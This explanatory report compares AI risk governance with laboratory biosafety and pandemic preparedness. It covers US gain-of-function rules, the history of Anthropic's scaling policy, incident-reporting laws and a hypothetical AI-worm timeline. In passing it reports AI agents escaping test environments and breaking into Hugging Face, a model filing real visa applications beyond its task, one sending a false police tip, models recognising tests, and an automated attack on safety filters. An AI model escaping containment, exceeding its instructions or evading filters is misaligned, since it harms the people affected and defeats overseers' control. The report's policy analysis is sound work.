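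However, a model's output depends partly on chance, so two identical copies that face the same computer may try different attacks. Guan and colleagues, quoted in Clark's AI research newsletter *Import AI 467* (2026), describe how different copies retry a difficult machine until one gets in. A flu virus finds a new route only through random mutations that happen to help it spread, while a copy that plans can change its route between attempts and could in principle avoid machines where it expects defenders to be watching.

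### Quarantine, immunity and natural decline

People who hear that AI is like a virus may expect what ends disease outbreaks to work on AI. This expectation is most reasonable for quarantine, since disconnecting an infected computer stops it from infecting others, and cutting links between agents reduces how many each can reach. But isolating a model has no natural end date, and the model may look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If a model's weights are public, anyone can also download a new copy after defenders isolate the old ones.

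The comparison with immunity is more misleading. Someone who recovers from measles is usually immune for life, but a computer cleaned of a worm is as vulnerable as before until somebody fixes the flaw that let it in. Vaccination is a better comparison, because a patch protects machines that have never been infected.

Clark extends the idea of immunity by suggesting that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Somebody tried something similar in 2003 by releasing the Welchia worm, which removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the patch against it, but Welchia's traffic clogged the networks it was meant to help. Cohen had anticipated part of this problem in 1984, when he wrote that a program for removing a virus would probably have to spread faster than the virus, unless owners shut down some of their services. An agent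 that enters a stranger's computer to clean it is also breaking in, unlike a white blood cell, which belongs to the body it protects.

An AI outbreak would not fade by itself. Computers don't become immune by being infected, and a copy doesn't weaken with age, so the number of copies falls only if people remove them, fix flaws or switch machines off. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers seven years later, although Microsoft had released a patch before the worm began to spread.

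## Borrowing rules from biological laboratories

Scientists and governments have spent decades developing rules for handling dangerous pathogens, and some people want similar rules for AI. The most direct example of borrowing is from 2023, when Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

### How laboratory biosafety works

Biologists match their precautions to the germ, using four biosafety levels.

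| Level | Typical germs | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing and ordinary laboratory hygiene |
| 2 | Germs that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or droplets |
| 3 | Germs that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Air that flows inward, and safety cabinets for all work with the germ |
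| 4 | Germs that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, in an isolated, filtered area |

The levels come from a US government manual that is only advisory, as GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains. Researchers pick a level before they start, based on what the germ does to people, how it spreads and what they plan to do with it. Some virologists told The New Atlantis that this leaves individual researchers too much discretion over germs that don't fit neatly into the rules.

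Institutional biosafety committees provide another check. Any institution that takes NIH money and works with altered genetic material must have one, with some members from outside the institution. Institutions have 30 days to report a significant accident, but must tell NIH immediately if an accident in a level 3 or 4 lab might have exposed somebody (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 NIH proposed extending its rules to all biohazards, including unmodified germs, while reducing the administrative burden on low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

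The US government also keeps a list of "select agents", such as the SARS coronavirus, and regulates who may possess, use or transfer them. These regulations have the force of law and apply to private laboratories too, whereas most of the other rules are conditions of a grant.

Finally, funding agencies review risky proposals before paying for them, when they can still change or refuse an experiment. An inspector who comes later may find that the new pathogen already exists.

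### The American rules from 2014 to 2026

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally exposed colleagues to anthrax and shipped samples contaminated with bird flu to another laboratory. Someone also found smallpox in a cardboard box in a National Institutes of Health refrigerator. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they pushed the government to make the first of five attempts to control it.

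| Policy | What it covered | Who decided | What escaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 pause | Federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The funding agency | Other pathogens, private money, and coronavirus work linked to Wuhan |
| 2017 framework | Federally funded work expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | The funding agency, after advice from a review committee on the projects it chose to refer | Private money, and the same Wuhan-linked work |
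| May 2024 policy | A wider range of risky federally funded research | Mainly the funding agency | Everything, because the policy never took effect |
| May 2025 order | Federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and for such work in countries such as China | Funding agencies, relying partly on scientists to report their own work | Private money |
| July 2026 policy | Federally funded research on any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes | The funding agency, after advice from a single federal review body | Private money and most purely computational work |

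The Wuhan-linked work was a set of coronavirus studies led by EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that passed some of its grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, suggested that the project was not covered by either set of rules because the virus had already adapted to human receptors, so experiments on how well it spread did not count as gain of function. Rules for risky virus research should at least have led somebody to examine the project, whether or not it had anything to do with COVID-19.

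The 2017 framework stopped very little. The New Atlantis found no proposal that officials had rejected outright. Two projects that predated the pause resumed, and the review committee approved a third with changes, though that project's funding eventually went to alternative approaches. GAO says the health department still publishes too little about its reviews of such research for outsiders to judge the results.

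The 2024 policy would have required special review for more studies, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but objected to how little the public would learn. According to Reason (2025), the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

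After the May 2025 order, NIH gave scientists 13 days to report any of their work that met the new definition (Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the rules, says that the government paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, an unlikely disease for the definition to cover because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

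The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a ban. It withholds federal money from research that has a substantial risk of outcomes such as making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the result could seriously harm society. Scientists must state in writing whether the ban covers their work, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

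The policy calls its review body "independent" and "third-party", but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision. Reason had pointed out a year earlier that oversight outside the department that pays for the research would require an act of Congress.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation find the wording vague. Lipsitch said the policy could be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The newsletter *Five Things* objects that some of the seven outcomes could cover routine work, such as making a harmless microbe resistant to an antibiotic. The requirement of serious harm to society should exclude that example, but a cautious scientist may not want to risk losing five years of funding. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,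 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, thinks the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the paused projects on hold until the agency has its own rules for applying the policy.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI systems into safety levels. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

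The scheme worked like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability in advance. This is the capability threshold.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If it can't rule the ability out, it applies a stronger set of safeguards.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back.

One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. The matching safeguards include filters on what people ask and what the model answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

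Without the fourth step, the levels would only have labelled models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of the AI laws in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks.

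### What became of the levels

The scheme soon proved hard to follow exactly. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for getting a model to perform as well as it can, and did not design the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses created minimal risk at most.

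It then moved away from the biological model in stages. In October 2024 it redefined the levels, which had described both models and safeguards, as sets of safeguards only. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to the threshold for biology and far from the one for automating research, so a single level can't describe it well.

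The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the levels only as names for safeguards that Anthropic already uses. For future models, it drops the lists of required controls, which Anthropic found "overly rigid", and calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is closer to the safety case that a nuclear plant operator presents to a regulator than to a biosafety level, but AI has no equivalent regulator to reject the argument.

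The February rewrite also weakened the fourth step. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safety measures. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that the company won't follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

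Both have a point, and the laboratory comparison helps explain why the promise was hard to keep. Virologists also compete, but a funding agency can impose the same condition on all its grantees, so no laboratory falls behind by obeying. Anthropic borrowed the levels, but there was no authority that could impose them on its rivals.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much now depends on judgement. Anthropic counts it as crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed fits two years of progress into one, so if a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

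In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic then wrote, on 9 November, that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

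*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The 2023 scheme would have required a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The announced pause does not stop Anthropic from using such models internally, where the risks of automated research mostly arise. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

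### Known germs and unfamiliar models

Biosafety levels work because biologists usually know which organism they are handling. They have decades of records on how tuberculosis spreads, for example, and engineers can test whether a filter stops particles as small as those that carry it. An AI developer, however, chooses its precautions for a training run before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Later tests may miss an ability because the testers didn't know how to bring it out, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

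Biological experiments can also produce surprises. In the early 2000s two Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally created a more lethal strain. They had chosen their precautions with only the original virus in mind. Such cases are exceptions in biology, whereas every new frontier model is partly unknown to its makers. Developers can still borrow the practice of setting precautions in advance if they prepare for the most dangerous model a training run might plausibly produce.

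The barriers also differ, because people look for ways past an AI model's safeguards. *Five Things* reports that the UK AI Security Institute built a fully automated attack on the filters of two developers. Harmful answers rose from 0% to an average of 25.5% against Anthropic's filters and averaged 75.6% against one of OpenAI's. The attack cost $210 to $330 per system. An unchanged filter may therefore pass its tests in January and fail in June.

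Anthropic used one scale both for keeping a model's weights secure and for letting the public use the model. Laboratory containment offers a precedent only for the first, because a level 4 laboratory never supplies its viruses to customers. The approval of medicines might be a better precedent for judging whether a product is safe to sell, since a company has to present its evidence before the sale.

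### Near misses and outside reviewers

The reporting rules transfer better, because they don't require anyone to know how dangerous the pathogen or AI system is. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 must report a possible exposure to NIH even if it harms nobody. An equivalent rule for AI would have applied when OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

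The reporting deadline also matters. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after discovering it. A 30-day limit starting at discovery would have allowed that delay, but a duty to report immediately would not. A limit starting at the breach itself would have expired before OpenAI discovered it.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses, built on existing biosafety reporting. It is meant for biology accidents that involve AI, such as a mistake in an automated laboratory, but the idea would also suit incidents in which AI systems leave their test environments. The agenda would also require proof of good biosafety from anyone who wants access to the AI models with the most dangerous biological abilities. That proposal applies laboratory rules to biological laboratories, so it doesn't depend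 on an analogy between AI and germs.

Outside review of AI follows the laboratory rules less closely. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, calls for a public report within 30 days and lets reviewers say whether they disagree. METR's November review shows that this arrangement can produce real criticism. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to approval by a trust that also elects much of Anthropic's board, and METR had no power to stop anything. The federal review body for pathogens can also only make recommendations, but they go to the agency that controls the funding.

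AI regulators could also copy the audits in the July 2026 policy. If developers had to declare which models were below a threshold, an auditor could retest a random quarter of those models. Developers would not know which ones the auditor would choose, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Rules that depend on grants

A five-year exclusion from federal grants could end a university career, but the leading AI companies don't depend on grants. Even in biology, the July 2026 policy states that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. It strongly encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures but does not require them to. GAO has repeatedly called for a single federal body to assess the risks from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but as of December 2025 the government had not created one.

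Governments have some financial influence over AI companies as customers. Under the July policy, institutions that ignore its advice may lose eligibility for federal contracts, but a similar warning would matter only to AI companies that need government sales. The select agent rules are a better precedent because they apply to anyone who possesses the agent, regardless of who funds the work.

Those rules rely on a list, but a list of AI models would soon be out of date. A regulator could instead list abilities, as Anthropic's thresholds do, but someone would have to test models for them.

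Biologists have also worked under rules that began as voluntary. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called for a pause on combining DNA from different organisms, and scientists complied. They drew up principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, and NIH soon issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Some admire the scientists for acting responsibly, while others think they wrote their own rules to avoid stricter ones from the government. This resembles the path from Anthropic's voluntary policy to the first AI laws, but NIH could enforce its guidelines through the grants it already paid.

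### Work just outside the line

Any definition leaves out some borderline cases. Even the July 2026 policy, which replaces lists with a general description of risk, exempts most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents. *Five Things* objects that taxpayers can therefore fund the tools and information that other countries need to do the banned experiments. The policy does apply once someone proposes to make the designed agent.

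Widening a definition also has drawbacks, as the paused tuberculosis projects show. A definition of dangerous AI broad enough to cover every risky model would probably cover many harmless ones too. But a precise cut-off, such as one based on the computing power used in training, would give developers a reason to stay just below it.

Unlike a virologist bound by a federal definition, a company that writes its own definition can also change it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, a few months before declaring it met. The July change clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and its later declaration suggests that it wasn't simply trying to avoid meeting the threshold.

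### A gain-of-function ban as practice

Some people who want to ban dangerous AI have considered campaigning for a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research first. The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* gives three reasons:

- Campaigners would learn skills that they could use again.
- If they failed, they would at least learn what doesn't work.
- Mistakes would cost less, because the author thinks that biology is much less likely than AI to kill everyone. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI might turn the industry hostile, or make one political party "the anti-AI party" and drive the other to oppose it.

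The author is unsure about the plan and recalls that leading biosecurity specialists weren't focused on a ban because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. Another participant is pessimistic about regulation in general because it seems to fail even in relatively easy cases. A third takes the lack of progress on gain-of-function research as a sign that humanity can't coordinate on AI.

As an alternative, some of them discussed a "pivotal act", in which one group uses a powerful AI system to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. One participant thought this was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than joint action by governments. Another replied that every government would treat such a group as an enemy, so the group would need an AI system that could defeat their armies. If that is right, a failed campaign against gain-of-function research would be discouraging,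 but it wouldn't make a pivotal act any more practical.

The United States took almost 12 years to go from a temporary pause to a ban, and the ban covers only federal funding. The policy encourages other countries to follow it but doesn't require them to. COVID-19 did more to bring about the ban than a decade of argument among experts, which suggests that it would be hard to ban dangerous AI before a disaster.

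An AI ban would also face much stronger opposition than a campaign in biology, from wealthy companies and a huge number of users. Success in biology therefore might not carry over to AI, though failure would suggest that an AI ban is out of reach for now. Using biology as practice also harms scientists. Those studying tuberculosis have already lost more than a year of work, and a campaign that treats their field as a rehearsal gives them little reason to support the next campaign.

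## Borrowing plans from pandemic preparedness

Biosafety rules are meant to keep pathogens inside the laboratory. Preparedness planners assume that one will escape or arrive from elsewhere, and they decide in advance who should detect it, whom they should tell and what happens next.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argues in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that AI policy should copy pandemic preparedness plans. Pandemics and AI emergencies can both arrive suddenly, before experts understand the threat, and leave little time to act. He would borrow five features of the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19: responsibility for threats that no other agency handles, clear roles for each agency, work with other countries, regular drills and direct access to the president.

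Wasil also points out differences between pandemics and AI emergencies. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand AI. Every pandemic involves a pathogen, whereas an AI emergency might involve a terrorist using a chatbot, a stolen model or a system that nobody can control.

### The preparedness cycle and its AI counterparts

Health planners think of pandemics as a cycle of prevention, preparedness, response and recovery (Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, *Responding to Pandemic Risk*). Chinese law divides emergencies of all kinds into four similar phases, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets out what AI developers and officials could do in each. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

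Three other documents supply most of the remaining proposals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three imagined crises. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with what to do once a system is out of control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for developers. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

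| Step | Against disease | AI counterpart | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Doctors' reports, genetic sequencing, sewage tests | Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of users' queries and of data centres, interviews with developers' staff | Zhang and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
| Notification | Governments tell WHO | Incident reports to government, and a hotline with trained staff | Zhang and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
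| Exercises | Simulated outbreaks | Simulated AI incidents, including replays of near misses | Wasil and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Stockpiles and surge capacity | Masks, oxygen, vaccine factories | Experts vetted in advance, and secure supplies of food, medicine and power | Zhang and colleagues; Gruetzemacher |
| Response | Isolation, contact tracing, lockdowns | Automatic cut-offs, withdrawal of a model, disconnected networks | Gruetzemacher; Zhang and colleagues |
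| Review | Reports on what went wrong | Root-cause analysis, and inquiries that don't assign blame | NIST, NSA and CISA; Zhang and colleagues |

Sewage testing doesn't need the cooperation of individual patients, and in several cities it often predicted spikes in omicron 5 to 10 days before official case counts rose. AI has no equally independent source of data, because the developers run most of the tests and hold the records of what users ask. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues suggest monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, and government auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. Cloud companies could watch their own data centres for models copying themselves, but would miss copies on hijacked private machines.

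Wasil and colleagues also worry about what happens between detection and response. A cluster of unexplained deaths would alarm any health official, but a junior official who hears that an AI system is rapidly speeding up AI research may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not see the danger. The researchers want plans with flowcharts, phone numbers and agreed triggers, modelled on the Department of Transportation's emergency guidebook.

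The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran its first AI exercise in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 experts met at a Microsoft building in Virginia to practise responding to incidents that threaten AI systems or anything connected to them. In the Hugging Face incident two years later, an AI system was the intruder, and the October guidance calls for developers to run drills for that kind of event too.

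Stockpiles are the weakest part of the comparison, because no supply helps against most AI failures the way masks help against almost any respiratory virus. The supplies Gruetzemacher has in mind are mainly for helping people survive the response. A government might have to shut down computer networks or electricity to stop an AI system. Secure supplies of food and medicine would reduce the harm from a shutdown, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

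Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidents and deliberate resistance. If many AI agents get into a spiral that people are too slow to follow, an automatic cut-off like a stock exchange's trading halt is enough, because disconnecting the agents ends the spiral. A system that works against its operators will adapt, so he proposes escalating measures: isolate it, then cut off networks and computing power, and in the worst case shut down power stations, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent extinction. In either case, officials have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. Many countries learned this in 2020, when they ended lockdowns while the virus was still circulating and cases rose again.

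None of this works unless people know who is in charge. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian organisations began naming a lead agency for each type of aid, such as shelter or health, before disasters happen. AI has no international equivalent. Even within the United States, responsibilities are unsettled. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the standards agency NIST, still lists clarifying who does what as future work.

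### Who has to report an AI incident

Reporting is the part of the cycle that lawmakers have done most about. The deadlines vary widely.

| Where | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | A voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with binding law |
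| United States, federal bill | 7 days | Proposed in June 2026 |

Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports on to Congress, and fines could reach $2 million (InternetUA, *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

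US federal law therefore still has a large gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident also involves a data breach, a loss to investors or some other recognised harm. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process, but the guidance that followed a few days later is voluntary.

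The guidance at least defines some terms. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator set, whether or not any outsider is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that seems to fit the first definition. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one and eventually filed 20 incomplete applications. The State Department processed none of them, so a law that counted only injuries or damage would not have covered the episode.

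As with the Medicare breach, much of the delay in reporting an incident can come before anyone notices it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Faster reporting therefore depends on better monitoring, just as a country can meet a duty to report a disease only if it has laboratories that can identify it.

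Fear of the consequences discourages reporting in both fields. A farmer who reports bird flu may lose the whole herd or flock, so Sharma and colleagues suggest fair compensation. Hoefer points out that an AI company that writes a frank report gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The European code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What international health law can compel

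The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on reporting outbreaks, bind nearly every country. A government has 48 hours to assess whether an urgent event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within the next 24 hours. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, which matters because governments sometimes hide outbreaks. WHO first heard of COVID-19 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission.

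WHO can declare an international emergency and recommend responses, but it can't punish a government for failing to report an outbreak, send in investigators without permission or enforce its advice. When South Africa quickly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa against WHO's advice. Such bans may discourage other governments from reporting new variants.

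The four questions would work for AI with hardly any changes. They also cover events that might become emergencies, so governments would have to report some near misses. But a government can only report what it knows. Health ministries learn of outbreaks from hospitals and laboratories that they often run or regulate, whereas governments would learn of most AI incidents from private companies. National reporting laws would have to come first, because a treaty between governments would not by itself have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner.

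In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The announced wording lets the two governments talk but does not oblige either to report anything, so on paper it is weaker than the health regulations. A channel between two countries may still be quicker in an emergency if the government being contacted responds.

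The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, goes further on sharing. In a pandemic, vaccine makers that join its scheme would aim to give WHO access to 20% of what they produce, at least half of it as a donation. Countries wanted this because of what happened with COVID-19. By mid-2022, 80% of people in rich countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with 16% in poor ones. But the agreement explicitly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. Negotiators also left the hardest part, exchanging pathogen samples for a share of the vaccines, to an annex that countries had to agree on before any of them could sign the agreement.

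Countries took more than three years to agree on the WHO Pandemic Agreement, even though COVID-19 had killed millions of people worldwide. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has since left WHO. Anyone who proposes a similar treaty for AI should expect governments to accept a duty to inform each other long before they let an outside body shut down an AI model.

### How the plans performed in COVID-19

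Before borrowing a plan, we should ask whether it worked. This table compares five countries' scores on the 2019 Global Health Security Index with their reported deaths in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Country | Preparedness score (out of 100) | COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | About 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | About 1,100 |
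| South Korea | 70.2 | 18 |
| Singapore | 58.7 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 5 |

These countries are hand-picked, and New Zealand is a remote island nation, so the table doesn't show that preparation is useless. The European figures discussed earlier suggest that it helped later in the pandemic. But the scores mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories and written plans, rather than how soon leaders would use them.

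Responding quickly to COVID-19 mattered a great deal. By mid-January 2020 evidence was mounting that the virus passed between people, but many health authorities waited for proof, and WHO took a month to declare an emergency. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan acted on the incomplete evidence with mass testing, contact tracing, border closures and masks. Sharma and colleagues credit this early action for the lower transmission and milder economic disruption there that year. They call it a "no regrets" approach, because early measures cost relatively little and officials can relax them if the threat turns out to be small.

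For AI, this reasoning applies only to small measures. Pausing a test for a day does a developer little harm, so it should pause at the first sign of trouble. Shutting down a country's internet or electricity on suspicion alone could kill people, and officials could not reverse that harm if the suspicion proved wrong.

Some plans also prepared countries for the wrong disease. Many governments followed their influenza playbooks and concentrated on distancing, hand-washing and cleaning surfaces. COVID-19 spread largely through the air in badly ventilated rooms, but official advice on ventilation and masks often came months later in Europe and North America than in East Asia. AI planners could easily repeat this mistake. A plan based on the Hugging Face incident would prepare a company for agents that break out of a test, but might not help if a thief copied the model. AI emergencies could vary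 widely, as Wasil points out, so relying on a single detailed playbook is even riskier for AI than it was for disease.

Governments spend heavily during a pandemic and lose interest afterwards, a pattern known as "panic and neglect". Sharma and colleagues attribute this to tight budgets, the difficulty of preparing for something hypothetical, and the fact that each country pays for protection that benefits all countries. People also underestimate the risk. A model cited by Sharma and colleagues estimates about a 20% chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 over the next decade. Averaged over time, that is roughly 2.5 million deaths a year.

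The pandemic office Wasil wanted to copy is a good example of neglect. By mid-2025 the White House had left it with hardly any staff, although the law that created it was still in force. AI preparedness looks closer to the panic stage. Most of the federal activity described above came within a few months of the Hugging Face incident, and it could be undone just as quickly in quiet years.

One way to prepare for disease outbreaks is to agree in advance on a trigger that releases money automatically. Sharma and colleagues say that such triggers should be simple, transparent, objective and easy to verify. A count of hacked machines could meet that standard, but a threshold like Anthropic's for automated research could not, because it depends on the company's own judgement of how fast its work is going.

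### A spreading AI worm, hour by hour

Suppose criminals release an AI worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, using a model anyone can download. It starts on 100 machines and doubles every six hours. The doubling time is invented, but it implies a speed between those in the Palisade study and in Guan and colleagues' tests.

| Time | Copies if nobody stops it | What happens | Does the health plan help? |
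|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | 100 | The worm starts to spread | Hardly. The model's developer has no idea, so nobody has anything to report |
| Hour 12 | 400 | A hospital's computer staff notice odd traffic and call a government hotline | Yes. Doctors are often the first to notice a new disease in the same way |
| Hour 18 | 800 | Analysts capture several copies and estimate how fast the worm spreads | Yes. This is what epidemiologists do with samples and early cases |
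| Hour 24 | 1,600 | The government warns other countries | Yes, if each has someone on duty |
| Hour 30 | 3,200 | Cloud companies shut down powerful machines that many of the copies rely on | Partly. It is like isolating the people who infect most others, but no virus depends on rented computers |
| Hour 36 | 6,400 | The worm reads a public warning and begins to exploit the flaw it describes | No. Viruses don't read health advice |
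| Hour 48 | 25,600 | Software companies release patches | Partly. A patch works like a vaccine, but only against one way in |
| Day 7 | | New infections stop, and officials must decide when to reconnect everything | Poorly |

Publishing a warning is the hardest decision in this timeline. The worm can read it too, so officials might first warn software companies and operators of critical systems, then tell the public once patches are ready. Security researchers often handle newly discovered flaws this way, but the delay leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

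The COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to arrive, far longer than a software patch takes, but they trained the immune system to recognise the virus wherever it appeared.

The health plan gives little guidance on when the emergency is over. WHO declares an Ebola outbreak finished after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the usual maximum incubation period. A copy of a computer worm could stay dormant for a year. Officials can look for remaining copies and fix the flaws the worm used, but no waiting period would make it safe to stop looking.

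Legal deadlines also look very different at this speed. The next table shows how much each emergency would grow between discovery and its reporting deadline, starting from 100 cases or copies. The disease doubles every three days.

| Time allowed | Disease | Worm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 126 | 1,600 |
| 72 hours | 200 | 409,600 |
| 7 days | 504 | Every machine it can reach |
| 15 days | 3,200 | Every machine it can reach |

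The health regulations allow at most three days to assess and report an event. That is tolerable for a disease but would be far too slow for this worm, so a plan would need automatic cut-offs and a hotline that people use before they are sure what they have found. The longer deadlines in AI law still suit incidents that don't spread, such as the visa applications.

### Tabarrok's case for pandemic preparation as AI safety

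The economist Alex Tabarrok wants governments to prepare for real pandemics because AI makes them more likely, so his argument doesn't depend on any analogy between AI and viruses.

Tabarrok compares AI to a tutor. He writes that anyone who has repaired a washing machine with a chatbot's help knows the difference between having a manual and having someone beside them who can work out what went wrong. AI can give the same help at a laboratory bench. AI companies' safeguards may stop some dangerous users, but nobody knows how many get through, and the safeguards won't cover models outside those companies' control. AI will speed up the discovery of vaccines, but people will still have to test, make and deliver them, and institutions may not keep up.

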